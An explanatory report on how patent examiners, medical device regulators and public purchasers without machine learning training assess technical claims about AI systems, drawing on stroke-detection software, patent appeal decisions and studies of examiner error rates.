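# How government examiners without machine learning expertise evaluate technical AI claims

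## What does a government examiner have to decide about an AI claim?

Governments employ officials to check what companies and inventors say about their technology before granting a right, a permission or a contract. Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, device reviewers decide whether a manufacturer may sell a medical product, and purchasing teams decide whether a public body should buy a technology. In this report, an examiner is any official who must accept or reject a technical claim, and an applicant is the inventor, manufacturer or vendor who made it.

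A growing number of these claims concern artificial intelligence (AI), often machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many examiners have never built a machine learning system but still have to rule on claims about one, usually from documents and test results that the applicant supplied.

### One product, three decisions

Suppose a company has written a program that reads CT scans of the head and alerts a specialist when it finds signs of a blocked large artery, a common cause of severe stroke. Doctors can sometimes remove the clot, a procedure called thrombectomy, but the benefit shrinks as the hours pass. The company applies for a patent, asks a regulator for permission to sell the program, and offers it to a hospital authority.

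The patent examiner reads patent claims, the numbered sentences that set the legal bounds of the invention. These differ from vendor claims, which are statements about what a product does, such as "finds 95% of blockages". The examiner asks whether the invention is new, whether a skilled person would have found it obvious, and whether the application describes it adequately. How well the program works has little bearing on the decision. Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) must also check that an invention is useful, but under USPTO's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* they first presume that the applicant's statement of usefulness is true. To reject it, they must show that a skilled person would more likely than not doubt it. They also may not ask for evidence of safety in treating humans or of the degree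 of effectiveness. Most of the court cases behind these rules concern drugs, but the presumption applies in every field. A program that missed a third of all blockages could still receive a patent, as long as the applicant did not claim otherwise.

The device regulator decides whether the program is safe and effective enough to sell for a stated use. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the market there through 510(k) clearance, in which the applicant shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared one such program, Rapid Vessel Occlusion (Rapid VO), which its manufacturer, iSchemaView, had compared with one of its own earlier products. In the clearance letter, the FDA warned the company that it had not determined whether the device complied with other federal laws.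 FDA reviewers also don't consider whether the idea was original or whether the device would be worth its price to a hospital.

A hospital authority has to work out how many more patients would get treatment with an AI program than with its doctors alone, how much sooner, and at what price. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service on value for money, assessed 13 AI products for stroke scans. For 9 of them, according to NICE's *Committee discussion*, reviewers found no published evidence that met their criteria. They found 15 accuracy studies of other products, but every study tested the software alone, although hospitals use it alongside a doctor. The committee could not tell whether doctors find more treatable patients with the software than without it.

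A regulator's favorable decision does not establish that a product will help a particular buyer, largely because the supporting evidence may measure only the program alone. iSchemaView's main test for the FDA did this, which is sensible for a product that only sends alerts. But the test does not show how much the alerts would help a hospital whose doctors already read scans quickly.

Stroke software from the company Viz has been through both kinds of review. The FDA permitted its sale in 2018 after the company submitted a study comparing the program with two neuroradiologists on 300 past scans, and evidence that it could alert a specialist sooner. NICE added Viz to its list only in May 2024, once the product's European safety marking was of a high enough class. Even then, NICE's *Recommendations* said hospitals could use Viz and two other products, e-Stroke and RapidAI, "while more evidence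 is generated". By that time, 99 of England's 107 stroke units were already using AI decision support. American buyers face a separate test because Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays only for items that are "reasonable and necessary", according to CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services*.

### What the test results mean

To build the stroke program, developers collect training data, which are scans that doctors have already labelled as blocked or not blocked. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. A high score on these scans proves little, since the program may have fitted quirks of those particular scans, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Developers therefore test the program on scans kept out of training, called held-out test data. The Government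 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, says in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that a test set should be large enough to give statistically meaningful results and representative of the data as a whole.

iSchemaView trained Rapid VO on scans from 74 clinical sites and tested it on scans from 33 others. Three neuroradiologists determined by majority vote that 113 of the 282 scans in the main analysis showed a blockage. The program flagged 95.6% of these (its sensitivity) and missed 5. It correctly left 90.5% of the 169 scans without a blockage unflagged (its specificity) and raised 16 false alarms.

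An examiner who knows both percentages can still misjudge the product, because 40% of the test scans showed a blockage and a hospital's own scans may show far fewer. If 100 in every 1,000 did, the program would raise about 96 correct alarms and 86 false ones at the same rates. Nearly half of its alarms would be wrong, compared with about one in eight in the test. Plain accuracy, the share of all scans that the program gets right, is an even worse guide, because a program that never raised an alarm in that hospital would be 90% accurate.

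Performance can also fall when the patients or equipment change. The program learned patterns from one collection of scans, and those patterns can be weaker or mean something different in scans from a new scanner or a population with other illnesses. The FDA file on Rapid VO contains hints of this. Sensitivity was 100% on scans with slices 0.625 to 0.8 mm thick and 84.0% on thinner ones. On scans from Toshiba machines, the program found two of three blockages, too few cases to support a conclusion, and its specificity was 75.0% on 16 scans, compared with 93.5% on 139 scans from GE machines. Performance can also decline over time, which GAO calls model drift. The FDA accepted in advance a plan that lets iSchemaView retrain the program without a new application if sensitivity or specificity drifts by more than 10%.

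### What the examiner cannot see

The company knows how it gathered the scans, how many versions of the program it built, which tests it ran and which results it left out, but the examiner sees only the file. If the developers had tried the program at five hospitals and submitted the results from the best three, every number in the file could be true and the examiner could still be misled, because even a careful reading would not reveal the other two hospitals.

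Even a choice that the applicant discloses can change the headline figure. iSchemaView excluded from its main analysis 32 scans with high-grade stenosis, a severe narrowing that stops short of full blockage. Sensitivity was 95.6% in the main analysis and 86.9% in a secondary analysis of high-grade stenosis. The published margin of error is consistent with a sample of 145, which is the 113 blockages plus the 32 excluded scans. If so, the program flagged only about 18 of the 32. Whether it should flag a narrowed artery is a medical question, and an examiner can raise it only because the company reported the exclusion.

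People further from the applicant have less information for judging an AI claim. FDA reviewers work from the full submission, but the FDA's public list of AI devices leaves out most of that material, as the journalist Carey notes in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. A hospital team that relies on the public summary therefore knows less than the regulator did. For example, the summary for Rapid VO gives the number of cases used in development as 631 in one paragraph and 6,264 in another. The FDA's reviewers may well know why, but a buyer with only the summary does not. Patent examiners learn the least about performance because they seldom have grounds to ask for test results.

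### Two ways to be wrong

An examiner who approves an unsound claim makes a false acceptance, and one who refuses a sound claim makes a false rejection. These are errors of the examiner, not of the program. A good stroke program will miss some blockages and raise some false alarms, and approving it is no mistake. Different people pay in each case:

| Decision | Who pays for a false acceptance | Who pays for a false rejection |
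|---|---|---|
| Patent | Competitors who must license, avoid or challenge a patent that should not exist, and their customers | The inventor, who loses the exclusive right and may already have published the idea |
| Permission to sell | Patients whose strokes the program misses, and staff who chase its false alarms | Patients who would have reached treatment sooner, and the manufacturer |
| Purchase | Taxpayers, and patients whose care the money could have funded | Patients of a hospital that goes without a useful tool, and the vendor |

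Experts who advised NICE expected hospital staff to catch a false alarm before an unnecessary thrombectomy, though perhaps after an ambulance transfer and time on a stroke unit. They thought doctors would probably find a missed blockage eventually, but the delay might rule out treatment.

An applicant learns of a refusal at once and can appeal, amend or apply again, but patients who would have benefited from the refused device seldom learn that it existed. A wrongly accepted claim may go unnoticed for years, until somebody collects results from use or a competitor goes to court. The number of complaints an office receives is therefore a poor guide to how often its examiners are wrong, or in which direction.

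The burden of proof strongly affects which error an office risks more. A US patent examiner needs grounds to doubt that an invention is useful before rejecting it for lack of usefulness, so some inventions that don't work will get through. An FDA applicant has to make the case for its own device, which shifts the risk towards refusing devices that do work. NICE took a middle course when it withheld a routine recommendation but let hospitals use three products while researchers gathered evidence. Its committee thought the products could plausibly be good value because, in the cost model, even a small rise in the number of thrombectomies would justify the price. But the modellers had no data on the accuracy of doctors and software working together, so they used experts' estimates.

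### Examiners and their own fields

These officials have technical expertise, but usually in a field other than machine learning. The USPTO hires patent examiners with degrees in science or engineering and groups them by technology into "art units", some of which handle mainly AI. The FDA official who signed the Rapid VO letter works in a division for radiological imaging. A metallurgist may know alloys thoroughly and still be unable to judge whether an applicant has fairly tested a program that predicts an alloy's strength.

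Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic Backchannel*, read 134 threads about AI on a Reddit forum for US patent examiners. Junior examiners found the terminology overwhelming, and other users advised new hires against joining AI-related art units. Some art units cover so many technologies that examiners struggle to learn how to evaluate AI claims. The posters may not be typical examiners, and some may not work for the patent office, so the threads show that the difficulty exists but not how common it is. The office plans to hire examiners "with AI experience and expertise", according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Presents AI Strategy as AI Patent Applications Soar by 33%* (2025).

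AI now appears in patent applications well beyond the units that specialise in it. About 80,000 US utility applications (the ordinary kind of patent application) involved AI in 2020, and USPTO's *Latest updates on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2023) puts AI's share at more than 18%. Patents containing AI appeared in about 9% of the office's technology categories in 1976 and in more than 50% by 2020. USPTO's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that AI applications appeared in 60% of technology subclasses in 2023, and that annual AI filings had risen 33% since 2018. A subclass counts toward that 60% if it has even one AI application, so the figure doesn't show how much of examiners' workload involves AI. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) finds that growth began earlier and was steeper in physics and electricity than in other fields.

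The office's economists produced these counts with a machine learning classifier, whose accuracy figure is misleading in the same way as that of the stroke program that never raises an alarm. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, point out that the original version's reported 87% accuracy means little when most patents have nothing to do with AI. Only 40.5% of the patents it tagged as AI really were, and it found only 37.5% of the true ones. If those rates held across all applications, the false tags and missed patents would nearly cancel, and a total such as 18% could be about right even though most of the individual tags were wrong. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, describe an improved version that also tags substantially more documents, so part of the rise from 50% to 60%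 may come from the change of method. Their definition of AI is also broad, including planning systems and specialised hardware.

Medical devices follow a different pattern, with most AI reviews concentrated in radiology. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, and its radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of them, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Pathology accounted for only 9, so its reviewers get far less practice with AI than radiology reviewers do.

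Purchasing teams can acquire AI they did not ask for. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, acquired software to track the maintenance of its buildings and equipment. Officials told GAO that the vendor included a customer service chatbot, although the agency had not required one.

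## How does a patent examiner judge a machine learning invention?

Patent examiners compare the application with earlier publications and with what a "person of ordinary skill in the art" would know. This person is a legal fiction, a competent practitioner who knows the relevant literature. An examiner who has never trained a model has to work out what such a practitioner would find familiar or easy. Examiners do not run the applicant's model or repeat the applicant's tests.

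### Assignment, reading and search

The office first assigns the application to an art unit, which does not require judging the model. An invention that applies machine learning to sonar may go to a sonar specialist. Japan has at least one AI specialist in every examination office, partly for such cases, according to the Japan Patent Office's *JPO’s recent initiatives on the examination of AI-related inventions* (2025). *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) is a decision by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's internal appeal tribunal. The application in that case was easier to place because it concerned machine learning itself, and it went to art unit 2128, in the part of the USPTO that handles software.

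The examiner next settles what the patent claims cover, giving each term its broadest reasonable interpretation. The main claim in *Desjardins*, which appears in full in Kilpatrick's *Patent Office Appeals Review Decision Suggests Policy Shift Toward Broader Eligibility*, covers a way to train a model on a second task without ruining its performance on the first. Researchers call that failure catastrophic forgetting. Training on the first task gives each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) a value. The method estimates how important each parameter was to the first task, then penalises changes to the important ones during training on the second. A simple version would minimise this total:

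error on the second task + the sum, over all parameters, of (importance × squared change in value)

Unimportant parameters can then move freely, while important ones stay close to their old values.

To search for earlier work, the examiner has to recognise this idea under other names. The obviousness rejection in *Desjardins* relied partly on a document called Mehanna, which described a way to measure the importance of a "feature". In machine learning, a feature is a property of the input, such as a customer's age, and a parameter is a number the model learns, such as the weight it gives to age. In a simple model each feature has one weight, so the two can correspond closely, but in a large neural network they do not. The applicant argued that Mehanna's features were not parameters and that its measure was a different quantity anyway. In a July decision refusing to reconsider, the Board called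 these arguments repetitive (USPTO, 2025). Patent law helps the examiner here only by dividing the problem up, so that the claim is compared with earlier documents phrase by phrase. The examiner still has to decide whether a feature is a parameter, which is a technical question.

Examiners can miss a relevant paper even when it uses plain vocabulary. One applicant proposed to measure blood pressure away from the heart, use a neural network to convert the reading into the pressure in the aorta, the body's main artery, and calculate from that how much blood the heart pumps. Examiners in Europe and the United States cited the same two earlier patent documents, according to Maucher Jenkins' *The misunderstood classic*. Neither cited a 2001 conference paper whose title described a neural network for estimating aortic pressure from the pulse in the radial artery, which runs to the wrist. A European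 Patent Office appeal board introduced the paper on its own initiative and relied on it in *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020). The USPTO granted a patent without this paper, the closest one in the European case. The US claims may have differed, so the grant wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Offices can reduce this risk by outsourcing searches or improving their tools. The Japan Patent Office spends 27% of its budget on examination and appeals, mainly to outsource searches for prior art (earlier publications). It has also built a tool that uses machine learning to reorder search results by how likely an examiner is to cite them.

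### Eligibility

An examiner also has to decide whether the invention is the kind of thing a patent can cover. US courts exclude abstract ideas, which the USPTO sorts into mathematical concepts, methods of organising human activity, and mental processes. Machine learning is largely mathematics and often does work that people used to do by thinking, so examiners in software fields regularly face this question.

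The examiner asks whether the claim recites an abstract idea and, if so, whether the claim as a whole puts the idea to practical use, for example by improving how a computer works. A claim that fails the second test can still be eligible if it adds an inventive concept. *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101* (Kim, 2025), an August memo to software examiners, contrasts two of the patent office's worked examples. A step of "training the neural network in a first stage using the first training set" recites no abstract idea, but a step of training a network with "a backpropagation algorithm and a gradient descent algorithm" does, because it names particular calculations.

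To a practitioner, both steps can describe the same work, since backpropagation and gradient descent are the usual way to train a neural network. The examiner doesn't need to know that and can decide by looking for named calculations in the claim. Oddly, an applicant who describes the training more precisely faces an extra question about eligibility as a result.

Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, also tells examiners to reject a claim on any ground, including usefulness, only if it more likely than not fails that test. An examiner who can't tell whether a technique is new or well explained should therefore allow it. Under this rule, ignorance of machine learning should lead examiners to accept bad claims, but appeals over disclosure show that some have confidently rejected claims in error.

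### Novelty and obviousness

A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document discloses everything in it. To find a claim obvious, or lacking an "inventive step" as Japan and Europe call it, the examiner may combine several documents or add common knowledge, but must explain why a skilled person would have done so. That explanation normally requires some sense of what people in the field do routinely.

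The Japan Patent Office has settled some of these judgements in advance by publishing worked examples. It issued five on AI in 2017, ten in 2019 and ten more in March 2024, according to its *Patent Examination Case Examples pertinent to AI-related technologies* (2024). The newest ten draw on what the office's AI specialists learned from examining applications.

In one example, an applicant claims a machine that answers customers' questions about financial products by feeding them into a large language model. An earlier document describes an employee who answers such questions by searching a database of past inquiries. The Japan Patent Office reasons that any skilled person would consider automating human tasks to save effort, and that putting questions into a language model was already a common way to do it. It therefore concludes that the claim lacks an inventive step.

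In a companion example, the applicant claims a method of adding background text to a question before sending it to a language model, while keeping the total within the model's character limit. This broad claim fails because an earlier method also added background text, and although it did not clearly mention a limit, cutting text to fit one was well known. A narrower claim covers a method that gathers related texts, extracts suitable keywords from them and builds the background text from those keywords within the limit. This claim succeeds because no earlier document showed that arrangement, it was not common knowledge, and it produced more relevant prompts.

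Using these examples, a non-specialist can identify what the applicant has added besides a language model and look for it in earlier documents. The specialists who wrote the examples have already decided that using a language model this way is ordinary. But their decision may not hold for older applications, because obviousness depends on what people knew when the applicant filed, and a practice that was common in 2024 may have been unusual in 2019. Examiners who copy the conclusion without checking the filing date could refuse an early application that deserved a patent.

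### Known techniques and new ones

After comparing the invention with earlier work, the examiner checks whether the applicant has explained it well enough to meet two requirements of US law. The first, enablement, is that the application must teach a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. USPTO's *2164.01 Test of Enablement* traces this test to a Supreme Court decision of 1916. The second, written description, is that the application must show the inventor actually had the claimed invention. An application can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a good programmer might work out how to produce the promised result even though the inventor never described a way to do it.

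To decide whether experimentation would be undue, examiners consider eight factors:

- how broad the claims are
- the nature of the invention
- the state of earlier work
- the skill of practitioners
- how predictable the field is
- how much guidance the applicant gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation remains

Several of these are hard for someone outside the field to judge. Predictability is especially hard because training the same model twice can give different results, yet patent lawyers commonly treat AI as a predictable art like other software, according to JD Supra's *Taking a Cue from the “Unpredictable Arts”*.

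*Ex parte Kirti* (2021) concerned Facebook's patent application for a way to choose which users see an advertisement. The system trains a model on users who meet the advertiser's criteria, then scores other users for similarity to them. The examiner objected that the application supplied no machine learning algorithm, only "a generic statement that basically says we can do cluster modeling with machine learning", according to the first part of Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board reversed this rejection because the application stated what data went into training, what the model should output and how the system would use that output. A skilled person would already know enough to choose a neural network or a linear regression, a simpler statistical method, and train either by well-known means.

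The examiner had demanded an explanation that any practitioner could supply. A machine learning application need not explain standard training methods, just as a patent on a new car need not explain how to make a tyre. The examiner had also rejected the claims for lack of written description, but argued that building the system would take undue experimentation, which is the test for a different requirement, enablement.

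In *Ex parte Allen*, decided later the same year, the Board reached the opposite result and upheld a rejection for lack of written description. IBM had claimed a system that combines a patient's medication records from several sources and scores each medicine to decide whether it should stay on the list. One claim covered a score for whether a medicine was a duplicate, combined with other scores into a total. IBM did not explain in its application how to calculate the scores. It wrote that the weights might come from an expert or "may be learned through a machine learning process, or the like". The Board required IBM to describe its own scoring method, even though a programmer could have invented one. This rejection affected only some subsidiary claims. The main claims failed for ineligibility and obviousness.

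The law firm Sterne Kessler wrote in March 2026 that the two results depended on what was new in each case. Facebook used a conventional model as one component of its system, while IBM's scoring was part of what it claimed to have invented. For any application, an examiner can ask whether a step is the applicant's contribution and, if so, where the application shows how to do it.

The distinction does not explain every decision. In *Ex parte El-Masri*, which Solve Intelligence also describes, the applicant claimed a display that selects advertisements for people in an elevator based on the logos on their clothes, their conversation and their hand gestures. The applicant argued that logo detection and speech recognition tools were widely available, but the Board upheld the examiner's rejection because the application gave no steps for using them. The application might have passed if it had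 named a few off-the-shelf algorithms and explained how to apply them. Arguing that a technique is well known is therefore safer when the application names the technique and the data to use with it.

*Ex parte Lev* (2024) concerned enablement. The applicants claimed a method for finding anomalies in unlabelled data with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains two neural networks against each other: one produces artificial examples and the other tries to tell them from real ones. By Sterne Kessler's account, the examiner listed 18 missing details, including:

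- the loss functions, which measure the networks' errors during training
- the layout of the architecture
- the parameters, weights or coefficients
- pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps
- an analysis of whether training would converge and remain stable

The applicants replied that GANs were well known and that only their new way of manipulating the data needed explaining. The Board accepted that the field was mature, with more than 10,000 results for GANs on Google Scholar, and that practitioners were highly skilled, but it still upheld the rejection. The application had called the task "extremely complex" and gave no working example, and the Board refused to let the applicants treat the network as a black box.

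Sterne Kessler suggests that the list works as a checklist for future applications. It would help an examiner who doesn't know where to start, but some items matter more than others. A practitioner who wanted to reproduce a GAN would care much more about stability than about the final weights, because the two competing networks can fail to converge, while retraining would produce weights anyway. An examiner who counts missing items without knowing which ones matter could repeat the mistake in *Kirti*.

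In *Ex parte Husain*, decided by the Patent Trial and Appeal Board in January 2026, the applicant claimed a sonar system that uses machine learning to form images. The examiner objected that the application gave no specific type of model, number of layers or training step, according to the second part of Solve Intelligence's *PTAB Case Studies of AI Disclosure Requirements*. The Board reversed, citing more than 35 paragraphs in the application that detailed how to generate and train suitable models. The claim also didn't require any particular level of performance, so less detail was enough. The application lacked examples, but the patent office's manual does not allow examiners to reject an application for lack of enablement solely because it has no working examples or no evidence that the invention works.

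The Board relied heavily on the applicant's assertion that skilled people already knew parts of the invention, and it encouraged the examiner to consider those statements when assessing novelty and obviousness. An examiner can do this without any background in machine learning, because the applicant, who knows the technology best, has to take a position that the examiner can hold it to. An applicant who calls a technique routine to excuse a thin explanation supplies evidence that the technique is not inventive, so an applicant who wants to claim it as new has to explain it.

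These decisions show how examiners and the Board reason, but not how often examiners are wrong. Lawyers selected these cases to advise applicants, applicants appeal only some refusals, and nobody appeals against a patent that the office should have refused.

### When a prediction counts as evidence

A harder disclosure problem arises when the applicant uses AI to predict what a product will do but never makes it. The Japan Patent Office gives the example of a family of fluorescent compounds for displays. The applicant trains a model on known compounds and uses it to find new ones that glow most strongly at wavelengths between 540 and 560 nanometres, with a glow that lasts between 5 and 20 microseconds. The model identifies two, A and B. The applicant makes compound A and measures it at 545 nanometres and 12 microseconds, but never makes compound B.

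The office would allow a claim to compound A and refuse claims to compound B and to all compounds with those properties. It would refuse the claim to B partly because the application gives no method for making it, and chemists cannot easily work one out from a structural formula. The applicant could satisfy the office about the prediction by making the product and reporting the measurements, by verifying the model's accuracy in the application, or by showing that specialists at the time of filing already accepted such predictions in place of experiments. Specialists in this field did not accept them at that time.

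A non-specialist can check the first of these by looking in the application for measurements of compound B. To find out whether the field accepts predictions, the examiner can look in textbooks or ask a chemist. Judging verification takes machine learning expertise. If the applicant reports that its model predicted wavelengths to within 3 nanometres, the examiner would need to know whether that figure came from held-out test data, and whether the test compounds resembled B, which is unlike the known compounds. Under the example, an examiner should look for verification, but the example gives no accuracy threshold and no test for whether the verification was fair.

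### Undisclosed training data in Europe

The heart output application failed in Europe over training data as well as obviousness. According to the European Patent Office's decision, the applicant had written only that the data should cover patients of varied age, sex, build and health, without saying which input data were suitable or giving one suitable dataset. The board concluded that a skilled person could not repeat the training and so could not carry out the invention.

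The gap also weakened the applicant's case on inventive step. The applicant had argued that its network would account for the way blood vessels distort the pressure wave between the heart and the limb. The board did not believe this, because the application did not explain how training would achieve it. The board observed that describing a network's weights as learned only identifies it as a neural network. Without the claimed advantage, the invention was merely an obvious alternative to an existing method.

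A non-specialist can test a claim effectively by asking what in the application, beyond the words "neural network", makes the promised effect believable. Maucher Jenkins argues that the board applied this test too harshly. The application described training on pairs of pressure signals, one from the limb and one from the aorta, and engineers had used this kind of network since the 1980s. Nobody can normally identify the part of a network that handles one physical effect, so the board should have invited test results. The board raised its disclosure objection only on appeal, and the applicant never answered it. If the applicant had contested the objection, the board might have decided differently, at least on disclosure.

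Later European decisions suggest that the standard is nonetheless stricter than the American one. In a 2022 case about personalised brain rehabilitation, the board found that the application gave no example training data, minimum number of patients or network structure, and called it "more like an invitation to a research program". In *Examining U.S. and Europe Patent Disclosure for AI Inventions*, Bhattacharyya, Distefano and colleagues (2023) list three further applications that European boards refused for inadequate disclosure while the USPTO granted patents on the US versions. They attribute some of the difference to US law crediting the imaginary practitioner with more creativity. They chose the cases to illustrate a contrast, so the cases can't show how often the offices disagree or which one is right.

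The examiner also has to trust the applicant that a description of the training data is enough, since nobody at the office trains the model to check. Mondaq discusses a proposal to have applicants deposit their datasets, as inventors have long done with biological material that they cannot describe adequately in words. Companies with valuable private data might prefer to keep it secret and forgo the patent.

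### Reply and appeal

After a rejection, the applicant can argue, narrow the claims or submit evidence. This can happen repeatedly, and the elevator application went through seven rounds of rejection before its appeal. Examiners have limited hours for each application, and the applicant's side usually knows the technology better than they do.

In December 2025, the USPTO invited applicants to use that advantage by submitting expert declarations on eligibility, which explain how a skilled person would understand the improvement described in an application. According to the National Law Review, examiners must weigh this evidence, but it cannot fill gaps in the application. An examiner may learn something true about the technology from a declaration. But the applicant chooses the expert, and an examiner without machine learning training may struggle to see what a more skeptical expert would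 have said.

When an applicant appeals, the Board reads the case afresh. It can correct a false rejection, as it did on disclosure in *Kirti* and *Husain*, but it can seldom correct a false acceptance.

### The 2025 shift away from eligibility

The examiner in *Desjardins* had rejected the claims only as obvious. In March 2025 the Board agreed and added an eligibility rejection. In September a special panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, removed the eligibility rejection but kept the obviousness rejection. The panel accepted that the claim recited mathematics but found that the claimed method improved how the model works by letting it learn new tasks without losing old ones. It criticised the Board for equating any machine learning with an unpatentable algorithm, and it named novelty, obviousness and disclosure as the proper tools for limiting patents, as Kilpatrick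 reports. In November the office made the panel's decision precedential, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025).

Examiners therefore seem to need more technical skill now. They could once dismiss a model as mathematics on an ordinary computer without understanding it, but obviousness and disclosure depend on what practitioners know. *Kirti* fits this argument well. The Board reversed the examiner on obviousness and disclosure but upheld the eligibility rejection because the application described no improvement over known machine learning methods. Without the eligibility rejection, Facebook's claims would have survived that appeal. *Allen* fits less well because the Board upheld the examiner on eligibility, disclosure and most of the obviousness rejections.

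Two features of the rules complicate the inference. First, examiners already had to assess every claim on every ground in their first response, as Kim reminded them in the August memo. The shift therefore adds no new questions, but it does remove a second check if they answer the technical questions badly. Second, eligibility has become more technical. In a December memo, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025) tells examiners to check whether the application has enough detail for a skilled person to recognise an improvement, and not to accept a bare assertion of one. To apply that test to *Desjardins*, an examiner has to understand why protecting some parameters would prevent forgetting.

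The inference is therefore plausible, though it rests on the rules and a few appeals. Comparing examiners' errors before and after the change would test it much better. If examiners do lack the skill, they would probably accept too many claims, because under the standard of proof, an examiner who suspects that a training method is routine but can't show it has to accept the claim.

Practice is still catching up with the new policy. Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) reported in March that *Desjardins* was already changing eligibility analysis. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB reverses 101 rejection under Desjardins framework* describes a later Board panel that followed the decision in reversing a rejection of AI business claims. Mondaq's *The progressively well established basis for AI subject matter eligibility* complains that some examiners have not followed the August guidance.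 Courts don't have to follow the guidance, so an applicant may get a patent under the USPTO's more generous reading and lose it when a competitor challenges it.

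## Do more time and expertise reduce patent examiners' errors?

Appeals expose examiners' mistakes one at a time, and only those that applicants contest. To learn how often examiners err, and whether more time or deeper knowledge would help, researchers have to judge thousands of decisions without knowing the right answers. Lemley and Sampat (2012) point out in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* that a ready measure of whether an invention deserves a patent would make the patent office's own job much easier.

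### Judging decisions without the right answers

Courts give the most authoritative rulings on whether a patent is valid. Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (in the National Academies' *Patents in the Knowledge-Based Economy*, 2003) found that judges upheld some examiners' patents more often than others'. But companies litigate only a small fraction of patents, and these rulings don't cover sound applications that examiners refused.

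Researchers can study many more cases by looking at inventions that a second patent office also examined. Lemley and Sampat found 2,140 US applications from January 2001 that also had an outcome at the European Patent Office by June 2008. The USPTO granted 525 of the 869 that failed in Europe and did not grant 128 of the 1,271 that succeeded there. If the European office were always right, the USPTO would have granted 60% of the unsound applications and failed to grant 10% of the sound ones. Lemley and Sampat don't assume the European office is always right, because it also faces complaints about lax examination. Disclosure rules also differ between the two offices, and the European failures seem to include applications that companies withdrew.

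Researchers can also compare examiners in the same art unit. Many supervisors told Lemley and Sampat that they assign applications by the last digit of the serial number. Two examiners should then receive similar batches, so a large gap between their grant rates suggests that at least one is making mistakes, though not which one.

Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, compare the text of the claims instead. They use software to convert each claim's wording into numbers, measure its distance from every earlier granted claim, and estimate how far away a claim must be to deserve a patent. Their data cover 20 million claims and 55 million examiner decisions from 2010 to 2015. More than 80% of claims were too close to earlier ones when applicants filed them. After examiners had made applicants narrow or drop claims, about 7% of the granted claims were still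 invalid, and nearly one patent in five contained at least one invalid claim. The share of patents is higher because a patent usually has several claims. If a patent has three claims, each with a 7% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is about 20%.

Other estimates differ. A policy report by SWI (2024) used three methods and put the office's rate of false acceptance below 9%, although it also counted any patent with an invalid claim as an error. On false rejections, Phillips and Schankerman (2026) report in *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast about the text study, that about a third of abandoned applications contained at least one valid claim. Some of those applicants may have given up for business reasons rather than because of an examiner's error.

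### Experienced examiners grant more

Lemley and Sampat tested an assumption held by many people in the patent world, that keeping experienced examiners would improve decisions. They used 9,846 applications filed in January 2001 and compared examiners within the same art unit. Examiners in their first two years at the office granted about 66% of applications, and those with at least eight years granted patents 11 percentage points more often. The newest examiners added roughly 6.5 earlier patents to the list of prior art in each patent they granted, while the experienced examiners added 1.7 fewer. The experienced examiners were also 13 percentage points more likely to grant a patent without first rejecting the application.

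On applications that the European office approved, experience made no significant difference to the US decision. On those that failed in Europe, the most experienced US examiners were about 12 percentage points more likely than the newest to grant a patent. This suggests that veterans do not grant more patents simply because they recognise good inventions faster. By this imperfect standard, the newer examiners' strictness did not lead them to refuse more good applications.

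Lemley and Sampat saw three possible causes: senior examiners have less time for each application, they face less supervision, and their technical knowledge may be out of date. Their data covered a single month of applications, so they couldn't separate these causes.

They also inferred that senior examiners were doing less work, partly because an immediate grant seemed to leave no room for negotiation. deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu (2021), in *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes*, dispute this. They point to examiner's amendments, which are changes that an examiner writes into the claims with the applicant's agreement before granting the patent. An examiner who has learned to settle problems this way can grant quickly without lowering the standard, and they argue that this learning accounts for most of the rise in immediate grants. Their explanation accounts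 better for senior examiners' speed than for those examiners' greater willingness to grant applications that failed in Europe.

### What happens when an examiner loses time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the USPTO's promotion system to isolate the effect of review time. Examiners move up the federal pay scale, usually from around GS-7 to GS-14, and each promotion cuts the hours the office expects them to spend on an application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, which Frakes and Wasserman use as their example of a complex field, a GS-7 examiner had 45.1 hours for an application and a GS-14 examiner had 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the hours fell from 19.7 to 10.2.

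They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and resolved by July 2012. Instead of comparing strict people with lenient ones, they compared each examiner with the same examiner at other grades. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a grant = the examiner's own baseline + effect of the year + effect of pay grade + effect of years of service

An examiner's grant rate rose at every promotion. By GS-14 it was 18.6 percentage points higher than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher once the researchers accounted separately for years of service. Among examiners they could follow through every grade, the rate rose by 10.4 points.

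Grant rates jumped at a promotion and then tended to drift down while the examiner stayed at the new grade, a pattern that experience alone can't easily explain. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build better rejections, but that each promotion takes away some of the time they need to build them.

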